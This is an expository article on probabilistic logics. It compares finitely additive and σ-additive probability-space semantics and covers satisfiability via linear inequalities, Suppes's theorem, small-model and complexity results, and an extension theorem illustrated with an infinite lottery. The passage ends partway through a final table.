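# Probability spaces as models of probabilistic logics: finitely additive and σ-additive semantics

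## What does it mean to give a sentence a probability?

Probabilistic logics are formal systems for reasoning about uncertainty. They take an ordinary logic, the base logic, and add statements about how probable its sentences are, for instance that the probability of rain tomorrow is at least 0.7. Logicians interpret these statements in probability spaces, where each point stands for one way things could be. The probability of a sentence is the size, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the set of points where the sentence is true.

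The probabilities of mutually exclusive cases add up. Anyone who builds a probabilistic logic has to decide whether this holds only for finitely many cases or also for infinite sequences of cases. Mathematicians outside logic almost always adopt the infinite version, called countable additivity. The need for it is less clear in logic, because every sentence is a finite string of symbols.

### Sentences, worlds and events

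Classical propositional logic builds sentences from atomic propositions p, q, r and so on, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). A truth assignment, or valuation, makes each atomic proposition either true or false. Truth tables then determine whether each longer sentence is true. For example, α→β is true unless α is true and β is false. An assignment is a model of a sentence if it makes the sentence true.

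The number of models grows quickly with the size of the language. In *Logics with Probability Operators and Quantifiers*, Ikodinović and Doder (2023) consider six people, any of whom may be an artist, be a barber, or follow any of the six, including themselves. This gives 6 + 6 + 36 = 48 atomic sentences, and so 2⁴⁸ truth assignments, about 281 trillion.

Someone who does not know which possible world is the actual one can distribute probability over the possible worlds. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, divides these worlds into those where a sentence S is true and those where it is false. The probability of S is then the probability that the actual world is one where S is true.

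Formally, let W be a non-empty set of worlds, and let each world w carry a truth assignment. Two worlds may carry the same assignment, and W need not cover every assignment there is. The event [α] is the set of worlds at which α is true. The connectives then turn into operations on sets:

- [α∨β] = [α] ∪ [β], because α∨β is true at a world exactly when at least one of α and β is true there.
- [α∧β] = [α] ∩ [β], by the same reasoning with "both".
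- [¬α] = W ∖ [α], the complement of [α].

Since α→β has the same truth table as ¬α∨β, the event [α→β] is (W ∖ [α]) ∪ [β]. The event for a valid sentence is W, and the event for a contradiction is the empty set. If β follows from α, then [α] is a subset of [β], so logically equivalent sentences have the same event.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, point out that a family of sets does not preserve the linguistic structure of the sentences that describe them. They therefore keep track of the sentences themselves, which lets them sort sentences by complexity and call a world random when it satisfies every sentence of probability 1 in a chosen class.

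### Algebras and measures

A probability space doesn't have to assign a probability to every set of worlds, so its definition starts with the family of sets that have one.

An algebra over W is a family of subsets of W that contains W and is closed under complement and finite unions. For example, the sets of natural numbers that are finite or have a finite complement form an algebra.

A σ-algebra is also closed under countable unions, that is, unions of infinite sequences U₀, U₁, U₂, … of its members. The family of all sets of natural numbers is a σ-algebra. The family of finite sets of natural numbers and their complements is not, because it contains {0}, {2}, {4}, … but not their union, the set of even numbers, which is infinite and has an infinite complement.

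A finitely additive measure on an algebra is a function μ from its members to [0,1] with μ(W) = 1 and μ(U ∪ V) = μ(U) + μ(V) whenever U and V are disjoint. One example again uses the algebra of finite sets of natural numbers and their complements, with μ equal to 0 on the finite sets and 1 on their complements. Additivity holds because two disjoint sets cannot both have finite complements.

A measure μ is σ-additive if the same law holds for infinite sequences, so that whenever U₀, U₁, U₂, … are pairwise disjoint, the measure of their union is the infinite sum μ(U₀) + μ(U₁) + μ(U₂) + …. Giving the numbers 0, 1, 2, … the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … defines such a measure. The 0–1 measure of the previous paragraph is not σ-additive, since each single number has measure 0 and all of them together have measure 1.

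A probability space is a triple ⟨W, H, μ⟩ of a set of worlds W, a σ-algebra H over W and a σ-additive measure μ on H. For example, two fair dice give a space of 36 equally likely pairs, in which the event "at least one six" has probability 11/36. Kokkinis (2019) uses this definition in *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* and gets the finitely additive version by replacing countable unions with finite ones. *Computabilities of Validity and Satisfiability in Probability Logics* (2014) also pairs σ-additive measures with σ-algebras and finitely additive measures with algebras. However, *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) also defines countable additivity on algebras that need not be σ-algebras, by requiring the measure of a countable disjoint union to equal the sum of the measures only when the union belongs to the algebra.

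A model of a probabilistic logic is a finitely additive or σ-additive probability space together with a truth assignment at each world. The model is measurable if [α] belongs to H for every sentence α that can receive a probability. In the propositional case, it is enough to check the atomic propositions, because H is closed under the set operations that correspond to the connectives.

### An example with four worlds

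Let the language have two atomic propositions, p and q. There are four valuations, and a small model has one world for each.

| World | p | q | p→q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both true | true | true | true | 0.4 |
| only p | true | false | false | 0.3 |
| only q | false | true | true | 0.2 |
| neither | false | false | true | 0.1 |

Every set of worlds belongs to H, and its measure is the sum of its weights. Write P(α) for μ([α]). Then:

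- P(p) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7
- P(p→q) = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7
- P(q) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

With only four worlds, a sequence of disjoint events contains at most four nonempty ones, so this measure is σ-additive if it is finitely additive.

Suppose we know that P(p) = 0.7 and P(p→q) = 0.7 but not the weights of the worlds. Only the world where p is true and q is false makes p→q false, so its weight must be 0.3. That leaves 0.4 for the world where both are true. The remaining 0.3 can be split in any way between the world where only q is true and the world where neither is, so P(q) can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Nilsson's general result for this inference is that P(q) is at least P(p) + P(p→q) − 1 and at most P(p→q). When both premises are certain, both bounds equal 1 and the inference is ordinary modus ponens. Some assignments are inconsistent. For example, P(p) = 0.7 rules out P(p→q) = 0.2, because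 p→q is true wherever p is false and so must have probability at least 0.3.

Nilsson calls these probabilities truth values between true and false. This is convenient, but there is a good objection to taking it literally, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces to Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams. The truth value of a conjunction depends only on the truth values of its parts, but its probability can change while the probabilities of its parts stay the same. In the table, P(p∧q) is 0.4. If the weights change to 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, P(p) and P(q) remain 0.7 and 0.6, but P(p∧q) drops to 0.3.

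A model with the same four worlds can fail to be measurable. Let H contain only the empty set, W, the pair of worlds where p is true, and the pair where p is false. H is an algebra that contains [p] but not [q], so q has no probability.

In this literature, "event" can mean either a single model of the base logic or a set of such models. Kokkinis describes a model as a probability space "where the events (also called worlds) are models for L", L being the base logic. In probability theory an event is a set of points, and the formal definitions in Kokkinis's paper follow that usage, since μ applies to sets. The table has four worlds and sixteen events. Both propositions are true in one of the four worlds, and the set containing just that world is the event [p∧q], with probability 0.4.

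### Probability outside the language and inside it

The probabilities so far have not been part of the language. "P(p) = 0.7" is a statement about the sentence p, and no combination of p, q and the connectives expresses it. This approach can also do without worlds and define a probability function directly on sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the conditions: P(α) is never negative, P(α) = 1 if α is valid, and P(α∨β) = P(α) + P(β) if α and β cannot both be true. According to the entry, finite additivity is enough because all formulas have finite length.

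A probability function on sentences is equivalent to a finitely additive measure on the events they name. Every measurable model yields a probability function through P(α) = μ([α]). Conversely, given P, we can take all truth assignments as worlds and set μ([α]) = P(α). This is well defined because sentences that name the same event have the same probability. If α and β are equivalent, then α and ¬β exclude each other and α∨¬β is valid, so P(α) + P(¬β) = 1. Since P(β) + P(¬β) = 1 too, P(α) = P(β).

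Languages with quantifiers need a further condition. Gaifman and Snir let variables range over the natural numbers and require the probability of "some toss lands heads" to be the least upper bound of the probabilities of finite disjunctions such as "toss 1 or toss 2 or toss 3 lands heads". This is an infinite form of additivity for sentences. It doesn't apply to propositional logic, which has no single sentence saying that some toss in an infinite sequence lands heads.

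The alternative is to put probability into the language itself. For each rational number s between 0 and 1, the language has an operator P≥s, and the formula P≥s α is true in a model when μ([α]) is at least s. Laws of probability then become formulas that a proof system can derive. For example, P≥0.7 p → ¬P≥0.4 ¬p is valid, since a probability of at least 0.7 for p leaves at most 0.3 for ¬p. The operators can also be nested. Kokkinis gives the example of a coin that may be counterfeit. If p is "the coin lands tails", P≥0.6 p expresses that the coin favours tails, and P≥0.8 P≥0.6 p expresses that this bias is at least 80% probable. The base logic can be classical propositional logic or another logic, such as justification logic, whose formulas t:α express that t is a reason to believe α.

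We can call an argument probabilistically valid if every probability function that gives its premises probability 1 also gives its conclusion probability 1. These arguments are exactly the classically valid ones, so a probability function outside the language doesn't change the consequence relation. Adding probability operators to the language, by contrast, introduces new valid formulas and raises the question of which axioms suffice to prove them.

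### A short history

Kokkinis credits Leibniz with the first proposal of a probabilistic logic. In 1854 George Boole developed a theory of probability on the principle that the laws for combining events should also govern the numbers that measure our expectation of them. The answer to one of his exercises is an interval. If it thunders with probability a, and both thunders and hails with probability b, then the probability of hail lies between b and b + 1 − a.

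According to Gaifman and Snir, Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a program of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language, though the language had no quantifiers. In Poland, Łoś took up the axioms in *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (1955), and in 1963 he named Keynes, Reichenbach and Carnap among those who had identified events with formulas. Gaifman extended the idea to full first-order languages, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss carried his work further. In the 1970s, H. Jerome Keisler introduced quantifiers that measure what share of objects has a property. Nilsson came to the subject from artificial intelligence, where designers of expert systems needed to reason from uncertain rules. In a 1990 paper, Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo moved Nilsson's probabilities into the language, with formulas that are linear inequalities between probabilities.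 The conference version, *Logic for reasoning about probabilities*, also covers events that are not measurable, for which belief functions replace probabilities. More recently, *On the foundations of logic and probability, II. Modal probability spaces* (2026) maps classes of equivalent formulas to the events of a space whose measure is countably additive by definition.

### Compactness and completeness

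Many of the questions logicians ask about these systems concern infinite sets of formulas. A set of formulas is satisfiable if some model makes all its members true. A logic is compact if a set is satisfiable whenever all its finite subsets are. Classical propositional logic is compact, so every unsatisfiable infinite set of its sentences has an unsatisfiable finite subset. *Probability Logic* (2018) defines compactness relative to a class of models, which matters here because the σ-additive models and the finitely additive models are different classes.

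Logics with probability operators are not compact. Consider the formulas "p has probability greater than 0" and "p has probability at most 1/n" for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Any finite subset of them has a model. If N is the largest n that occurs in the subset, take two worlds, with p true at only one of them, and give that world weight 1/N. The whole set has no model, because no positive number is at most 1/n for every n. The argument uses only one event and its complement, so it holds for both finitely additive and σ-additive measures.

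A formula is valid if it is true in every model, and it is a consequence of a set of formulas if it is true in every model of that set. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is valid and everything it derives from premises is a consequence of them. It is weakly complete if it proves every valid formula, and strongly complete if it derives every consequence of every set of premises, finite or infinite. For a compact logic with finite proofs, weak and strong completeness differ little, because any consequence of infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them. With probability operators, the difference matters. The formulas "p has probability at most 1/n", for all n, together imply that p has probability 0, but no finite set of them does, so a sound proof that uses only finitely many of these premises cannot derive it.

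## When is a statement such as "p has probability at least 0.7" true?

The formula P≥0.7 p is true in a model when the set of worlds where p is true has measure at least 0.7. A full definition must also specify the formulas and ensure that the measure exists. Kokkinis gives such a definition for any base logic L that extends classical propositional logic, and calls the resulting logic PL, the non-iterated probabilistic logic over L. When L is classical propositional logic, PL is the logic that Ognjanović, Rašković and Marković call LPP₂.

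### The language

Formulas come in two layers. The lower layer consists of the sentences of L. They combine basic formulas by ¬ and ∧, with ∨ and → as abbreviations. In classical logic the basic formulas are the atomic propositions, and in justification logic they also include the formulas t:α. The upper layer consists of probability formulas A, which have this grammar:

A ::= P≥s α | ¬A | A ∧ A

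Here s is a rational number from 0 to 1 and α is a sentence of L. Connectives cannot join expressions from different layers, so P≥0.7 p ∧ ¬P≥0.4 q is a formula but p ∧ P≥0.4 q is not. P≥0.8 P≥0.6 p is not a formula either, because nested operators need richer models.

The grammar contains only "at least". The other comparisons are abbreviations:

- "less than": P<s α stands for ¬P≥s α.
- "at most": P≤s α stands for P≥1−s ¬α.
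- "more than": P>s α stands for ¬P≤s α.
- "exactly": P=s α stands for P≥s α ∧ P≤s α.

The definition of "at most" relies on the probabilities of α and ¬α adding up to 1. For instance, p has probability at most 0.3 exactly when ¬p has probability at least 0.7.

### Models and truth

A model is a quadruple M = ⟨W, H, μ, v⟩, where ⟨W, H, μ⟩ is a probability space and v assigns an evaluation to each world w. The evaluation makes every basic formula true or false at w, and truth tables determine the truth values of compound formulas. Kokkinis requires every model to be measurable, meaning that for every sentence α of L, the set [α] of worlds where α is true belongs to H.

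Truth in M works as follows:

- P≥s α is true if μ([α]) ≥ s.
- ¬A is true if A is not true, and A ∧ B is true if both A and B are.
- A bare sentence α of L is true if [α] = W.

Without the measurability requirement, the clause for P≥s α could leave its truth value undefined. In the four-world model whose algebra H contains [p] but not [q], μ([q]) has no value. We could count P≥s q as false in such cases, but then P≥0 q would be false and "q has probability less than 0" would be true. In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo use belief functions for such events, so the value of q is the measure of the largest member of H contained in [q]. In the four-world model, the only member of H contained in [q] is the empty set, and the same holds for [¬q], so q and ¬q both get the value 0 and additivity fails.

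The clause for bare sentences is stricter than "probability 1" because it requires truth at every world, including those of measure 0. If a model has two worlds with weights 1 and 0, and p is true only at the first, then P≥1 p is true in the model but p is not. The negation ¬p is not true in the model either, because it fails at the first world. For a probability formula A, by contrast, exactly one of A and ¬A is true in every model. Some versions of these logics leave out bare sentences. Kokkinis keeps them so that PL extends L, and notes that the choice makes practically no difference to deciding whether a formula has a model.

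### From a formula to linear inequalities

That problem, called satisfiability, reduces to solving linear inequalities. Suppose A is a probability formula.

1. Rewrite A as a disjunction of conjunctions in which every conjunct has the form P≥s α or P<s α. A has a model if and only if one of these conjunctions has one.
2. List the state descriptions. A state description is a conjunction that contains every basic formula occurring in A, either plain or negated. With n basic formulas there are 2ⁿ of them, and exactly one is true at each world. Every sentence α in A is therefore equivalent to a disjunction of state descriptions.
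3. Write xₖ for the probability of the k-th state description. State descriptions exclude one another, so P(α) is the sum of the xₖ that belong to α. Each conjunct becomes a linear inequality. Add the conditions that no xₖ is negative and that they sum to 1.

Every model of the conjunction gives a solution. Conversely, a solution gives a model with one world of weight xₖ for each state description of positive weight, provided that L has a model for each of these state descriptions. Classical logic always has one, but justification logic sometimes has none, because s·t must justify β whenever s justifies α→β and t justifies α. A state description that affirms s:(α→β) and t:α but denies (s·t):β therefore gets weight 0.

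Modus ponens with uncertain premises shows the method at work. Suppose P(p) ≥ 0.7 and P(p→q) ≥ 0.7. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ be the probabilities of p∧q, p∧¬q, ¬p∧q and ¬p∧¬q. The system is:

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.7, from the premise about p
- x₁ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 0.7, from the premise about p→q
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1, with no xₖ negative

Adding the inequalities for the two premises gives 1 + x₁ ≥ 1.4, so x₁ ≥ 0.4. Therefore P(q) = x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0.4. The weights 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.3 satisfy both premises and give q a probability of exactly 0.4, so no better lower bound exists.

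Adding the claim that q has probability less than 0.4 adds the inequality x₁ + x₃ < 0.4 to the system. This contradicts x₁ ≥ 0.4, so the system has no solution. The formula P≥0.7 p ∧ P≥0.7 (p→q) → P≥0.4 q is therefore valid. The premises put no upper limit on P(q), since a single world where p and q are both true satisfies them. The limit of 0.7 found earlier came from premises with probability exactly 0.7.

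Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou studied a closely related problem in 1988 under the name PSAT, for probabilistic satisfiability. The problem is to decide whether some distribution over truth assignments gives each sentence in a list its stated probability. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) includes an instance in which p∨q, p∨r and q∨r are certain and p, q and r each have probability 0.6. No distribution satisfies these constraints, because every truth assignment with positive probability must make at least two of p, q and r true. P(p) + P(q) + P(r) must therefore be at least 2, but the stated probabilities sum to 1.8.

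### Suppes's theorem

The bound of 0.4 is also a case of a theorem that Patrick Suppes published in 1966. Call U(α) = 1 − P(α) the uncertainty of α. If the premises γ₁, …, γₙ classically entail φ, then

U(φ) ≤ U(γ₁) + … + U(γₙ).

The bound holds because at least one premise is false wherever φ is false, so [¬φ] lies inside the union of the events [¬γ₁], …, [¬γₙ]. The measure of a finite union is at most the sum of the measures. In the modus ponens example, each premise has uncertainty at most 0.3, so q has uncertainty at most 0.6 and probability at least 0.4.

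Small uncertainties can add up to a large one. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each premise "this ticket loses" has uncertainty 1/1,000. The conclusion "every ticket loses" has uncertainty 1, the sum of the premises' uncertainties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the premises are consistent and the argument needs each of them, some probability function makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to this sum.

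Suppes's bound on the uncertainty of a conclusion is too high when an argument has more premises than it needs, and Ernest Adams refined it. Take the premises p, q, r and u, with probabilities 10/11, 9/11, 9/11 and 7/11, and the conclusion p∧(q∨r). Suppes's bound is 9/11, and dropping u, which the argument doesn't need, lowers it to 5/11. Adams looks for minimal sets of premises whose removal makes the argument invalid, which here are {p} and {q, r}. He gives a premise the weight 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest such set containing it, or 0 if there is none. So the uncertainty of p counts fully, the uncertainties of q and r count half each, and that of u doesn't count. The resulting bound of 3/11 is the best possible, because the conclusion has exactly this uncertainty if q and r are false at the same worlds and p is true at all those worlds.

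Doty (2026), in *Suppes' Theorem For Probability Logic*, proves the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. Doty's axioms are the three finitely additive conditions on probability functions that the Stanford Encyclopedia lists, with "provable" in place of "valid". Doty also proves the converse, so the inequality holds for all probability functions if and only if the premises entail φ. If the premises do not entail φ, some truth assignment makes them all true and φ false. Giving that assignment probability 1 makes the uncertainty of each premise 0 and the uncertainty of φ 1, which violates the inequality.

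The file also contains what Doty calls a collapse theorem, which states that an inequality of the form P(φ) ≤ P(ψ₁) + … + P(ψₙ) holds for all probability functions if it holds for those that take only the values 0 and 1. This is because every probability function on finitely many atomic propositions is a weighted average of 0–1 functions, and averaging preserves linear inequalities. Averaging does not preserve disjunctions of inequalities. For example, "P(p) = 0 or P(p) = 1" holds for every 0–1 function but fails when P(p) = 1/2.

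Doty defends finite additivity with an argument about software that represents propositions as finite formulas. Treat equivalent sentences as one element of an algebra. Infinitely many sentences may then have a least upper bound, the strongest sentence that every one of them entails. If probability were countably additive in this algebra, the least upper bound of mutually exclusive sentences would have the sum of their probabilities. A theorem of Horn and Tarski rules this out, and for propositional logic the proof is short:

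- List all satisfiable sentences as α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on.
- Split each αₖ into 2ᵏ⁺¹ mutually exclusive satisfiable sentences, by conjoining it with k + 1 atomic propositions that do not occur in it, each plain or negated. At least one of these sentences, call it βₖ, has probability at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
- The probabilities of β₁, β₂, β₃, … sum to at most 1/2. Removing overlaps to make the sentences mutually exclusive only lowers the sum.
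- If a sentence γ is not valid, ¬γ is on the list as some αₖ. Then βₖ entails ¬γ and cannot entail γ. So only valid sentences follow from every βₖ, and the least upper bound has probability 1.

The result does not affect σ-additive measures on worlds. In a probability space, the union of [β₁], [β₂], [β₃], … can have measure 1/2 or less, even though W is the only event named in the language that contains this union.

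### Small models

Single formulas of PL never need such infinite unions, because a satisfiable formula always has a finite model. Kokkinis adapts this small model theorem from Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo. Let |A| be the number of symbols in A, counting each operator P≥s as one, and let ‖A‖ be the number of bits in the longest index s. If a probability formula A has a model, it has one with these properties:

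- There are at most |A| worlds, and every set of worlds is measurable.
- Each world has a rational weight, whose length in bits is at most of the order of |A|·‖A‖ + |A|·log|A|.

To bound the number of worlds, we start from any solution of the linear system and turn each inequality into an equation by fixing its left side at its value in that solution. Together with the condition that the weights sum to 1, this gives r equations. If more than r weights are positive, linear algebra gives a way to shift weight among them that leaves all r sums unchanged. We shift until some weight reaches 0, and repeat until at most r weights are positive. Since r is at most one more than the number of operators in A, it never exceeds |A|. For example, the 48 atomic sentences about six people have about 281 trillion truth assignments, but a satisfiable formula about them with ten probability operators has a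 model with at most eleven worlds.

The bound on the length of the weights needs more care. Kokkinis reuses the same equations and applies Cramer's rule, which expresses a solution as a quotient of determinants. This works only if all the numbers in the equations come from the formula, and they may not. For example, if the system is x < 1 and the known solution is 1/√2, the equation becomes x = 1/√2, which has no rational solution. The theorem still holds, by a different proof in *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023). That proof adds a variable to each inequality to take up the slack, and takes the solution that satisfies the strict inequalities by the widest margin. This solution lies at a corner of the region of solutions, where Cramer's rule involves only integers from the formula, after multiplying out the denominators.

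It follows that no single formula of PL distinguishes finitely additive models from σ-additive ones. If a formula has a finitely additive model, the reduction to inequalities goes through, since it uses only finite additivity, and the theorem supplies a finite model, which is automatically σ-additive. Conversely, every σ-additive model is finitely additive. The same formulas are therefore satisfiable in both semantics, and the same formulas are valid. This extends to finite sets of probability formulas, because we can join them into one conjunction, but it does not extend directly to infinite sets. For example, the set of formulas that assign p₁∧…∧pₙ the probability 1/2ⁿ, for every n, has no finite model.

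The theorem also lets us show that satisfiability in PL is NP-complete when the base is classical. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. Here a small model is such a certificate, and we check it by adding up the weights for each operator and evaluating the connectives. Satisfiability in PL is also at least as hard as satisfiability in propositional logic, the standard NP-complete problem, because α has a model exactly when P>0 α has one. Adding probabilities to classical logic therefore does not move satisfiability into a harder class.

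For other base logics, checking a certificate also requires testing whether each state description has a model. In the basic justification logic J, this test is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Satisfiability for the probabilistic logic over J is then complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in NP with an NP oracle. Satisfiability in J without probabilities is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so here too adding probabilities does not raise the complexity class.

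### Linear inequalities as formulas

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo start from a richer language, in which a basic probability formula is itself a linear inequality:

a₁P(φ₁) + … + aₙP(φₙ) ≥ b

The coefficients and b are rational numbers. The formula P≥s α is the special case P(α) ≥ s. The richer language also expresses comparisons without numbers, such as P(p) − P(q) ≥ 0 for "p is at least as probable as q".

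According to a comparison by Demey and Sack, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, two models that agree on all formulas built from P≥s also agree on all linear formulas, but no single formula built from P≥s is true in exactly the models where P(p) − P(q) ≥ 0. Such a formula contains only finitely many thresholds, all rational. Suppose a model has four worlds, one for each combination of p and q, with p and q equally probable and irrational weights chosen so that no event except the empty set and W has a probability equal to a threshold. Moving a small enough weight from the world where only p is true to the world where only q is true changes no comparison with a threshold. The formula therefore keeps its truth value, but p is now less probable than q.

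The reduction to linear systems works as before, with the formula's coefficients in the inequalities. Satisfiable linear formulas therefore have small models too, the satisfiability problem for linear formulas is NP-complete, and no single linear formula distinguishes finite additivity from σ-additivity. *An extension of the probability logic LPP₂* (Stojanović, Kaplarević-Mališić and Ognjanović, 2010) gives a strongly complete axiom system for the linear language, whereas the original system is only weakly complete.

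With products of probabilities, a formula can express that two events are independent, or compare conditional probabilities. It can also force irrational values. In an example from Ibeling and colleagues, A∧B has probability 1/2 and the probability of A given B equals that of B, so P(B)² = 1/2 and P(B) = 1/√2. Every satisfiable formula still has a finite model, with one world for each state description, so the finitely additive and σ-additive semantics agree on which formulas are satisfiable. But the weights in that model may be irrational, so they can no longer serve as a short certificate of satisfiability.

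### Complexity results since 2023

Ibeling and colleagues show that satisfiability is NP-complete for languages that only compare or add probabilities. It is ∃ℝ-complete for languages with even a little multiplication, such as one with only equalities and independence statements. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in the real numbers, and researchers conjecture that it is harder than NP.

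Other work adds a summation operator, which lets a short formula stand for a sum over all values of its variables. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) proves that this raises the complexity of the basic and linear languages from NP to NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP procedure can solve with an oracle for counting problems. Counting is involved because a sum over all truth assignments can count how many of them satisfy a sentence. For the polynomial language, *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) introduces the class succ-∃ℝ, the counterpart of ∃ℝ for systems of polynomials written in compressed form.

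| Formulas may contain | Without summation | With summation |
|---|---|---|
| Single probabilities | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Linear combinations | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Polynomials | ∃ℝ-complete | succ-∃ℝ-complete |

In *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) look for sets of linear inequalities whose satisfiability is easier to decide. They draw a graph that links two variables when both occur in the same probability term, and use its treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. Inequalities about p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃, p₃→p₄ and so on form a chain, which has treewidth 1 however long it is. If the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, with an exponent that does not depend on the bounds. Propositions have only two values, so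 bounding the treewidth is enough for them. The algorithm uses the tree-like structure to fix in advance which hidden variables a model needs, then finds their probabilities with a linear program of moderate size. Under standard assumptions, the result does not extend to polynomial inequalities.

In another tradition, "α is probable" is true to a degree equal to the probability of α. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár's *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (2025) combines this approach with operators for knowledge or action, using finitely additive measures. It shows that deciding whether one formula follows from others at a world is PSPACE-complete if each world has access to only finitely many others. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

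In all these languages, formulas refer to particular sentences. Speranski (2024) instead studies a language with quantifiers over events, and shows that for a broad range of classes of probability spaces, the true formulas reduce to second-order arithmetic, the theory of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The small model theorem fails for this language, because one formula can express that every event of positive probability contains another event with a smaller positive probability, and only an infinite space can make that formula true.

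## Does σ-additivity matter if only propositional sentences are measured?

For a single formula of PL, the choice between the two semantics makes no difference, because every satisfiable formula has a finite model. An infinite set of formulas may have only infinite models, so it needs a different argument. Given any finitely additive model, we build a σ-additive one that gives every propositional sentence the same probability. The worlds of the new model are all the valuations of the language.

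### The extension theorem

Let the atomic propositions be p₀, p₁, p₂, …, and let M be a finitely additive model with worlds W and measure μ. Write V for the set of all valuations and V(α) for the set of valuations that make α true. A valuation is an infinite sequence of truth values, so V has as many members as there are real numbers. The sets V(α) form an algebra and are called cylinder sets in measure theory. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) points out that every cylinder set corresponds to a propositional formula. Each V(α) restricts only finitely many terms of the sequence because α contains only finitely many atomic propositions.

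The construction has three steps.

1. **Copy the probabilities.** Set ν(V(α)) = μ([α]). This is well defined, because equivalent sentences name the same event. If V(α) and V(β) are disjoint, then no world of M makes both sentences true, so [α] and [β] are disjoint too. Hence ν is finitely additive.
2. **Check infinite unions within the algebra.** Suppose V(α) is the union of pairwise disjoint sets V(α₀), V(α₁), V(α₂), …. Every valuation that makes α true makes some αᵢ true, so the set {α, ¬α₀, ¬α₁, ¬α₂, …} has no model. By compactness, some finite subset has no model either. There is therefore a number n such that V(α) lies inside V(α₀) ∪ … ∪ V(αₙ). The sets after V(αₙ) also lie inside V(α) but are disjoint from the first n + 1, so they are empty. The infinite sum has only finitely many nonzero terms, and finite additivity makes it equal to ν(V(α)).
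3. **Extend the measure.** Carathéodory's theorem states that a measure on an algebra, if it is σ-additive there, has exactly one σ-additive extension to the smallest σ-algebra containing that algebra.

To define the extension in Carathéodory's theorem on a set, we cover the set with a sequence of events V(α₀), V(α₁), …, add up their probabilities, and take the greatest lower bound of the totals over all such covers. By Step 2, no cover of V(α) has a total below ν(V(α)), so the extension agrees with ν on each V(α). The extension is unique because two σ-additive measures that agree on every set in an increasing or decreasing sequence also agree on its limit. By the monotone class lemma, if they agree on the algebra, they agree on the whole σ-algebra.

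The only special fact about propositional logic that the proof uses is compactness, which has a short proof when the language is countable. Suppose every finite subset of a set Γ of sentences has a model. If every finite subset has a model in which p₀ is true, we make p₀ true. Otherwise some finite subset Δ has no such model. For any finite subset Δ′, the union Δ ∪ Δ′ is finite and so has a model, in which p₀ must be false, so we can make p₀ false. We treat p₁, p₂ and the rest in the same way, keeping the earlier choices. Each sentence of Γ contains only finitely many atomic propositions, so finitely many choices settle its truth value. That value must be "true", because the sentence has a model that agrees with those choices.

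*On probability and logic* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion with "stochastic valuations", which are random assignments of truth values. Each probability assignment to formulas induces exactly one stochastic valuation, which in turn determines the original assignment. So it makes no difference whether one starts with probabilities for formulas or for valuations.

The extended measure also applies to sets that no sentence defines. For example, the set containing only the valuation that makes every atomic proposition true is the intersection of the events V(p₀), V(p₀∧p₁), V(p₀∧p₁∧p₂) and so on, so its probability is the limit of theirs. If the atomic propositions stand for independent tosses of a fair coin, these events have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and the limit is 0. The same measure gives probability 1 to another such set, the valuations in which the share of heads converges to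 1/2. Every set B in the σ-algebra can still be approximated by events V(α). By a theorem in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, for every ε > 0 there is an event V(α) that differs from B only on a set of measure less than ε.

### The infinite lottery

A lottery has tickets 0, 1, 2, … and exactly one winner. The worlds are the natural numbers, and pₙ, "ticket n wins", is true only at world n. If all tickets have the same chance, that chance must be 0, since any positive number added to itself enough times exceeds 1.

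Every sentence about this lottery is true at either finitely many worlds or all but finitely many. A sentence whose atomic propositions are all among p₀, …, p_N has the same truth value at every world after N, because those propositions are all false there. We can therefore use the 0–1 measure μ described earlier, which gives 0 to finite sets and 1 to their complements. It is the limit of fair lotteries with n tickets, where each ticket has probability 1/n, so the probability of any fixed finite set of tickets tends to 0 as n grows. Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Finitely Additive Measures on Boolean Algebras*, call measures that give 0 to all finite sets "free" and classify them by how uniform probability measures approximate them.

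This measure is not σ-additive, so countable additivity rules the lottery out. Bruno de Finetti, who helped develop the subjective theory of probability, saw this as a reason to reject countable additivity. According to Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), he also thought finite additivity was strong enough for the theorems about repeated independent trials.

By the extension theorem, μ yields a σ-additive measure on V, which gives weight 1 to the valuation that makes every pₙ false. To see why, let α be a sentence with atomic propositions from p₀, …, p_N. These propositions are all false at every world after N. So α is true at the all-false valuation exactly when it is true at all worlds after N, which is exactly when μ([α]) = 1.

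| Sentence | Tickets whose win makes it true | Probability in the lottery | Value at the all-false valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | false |
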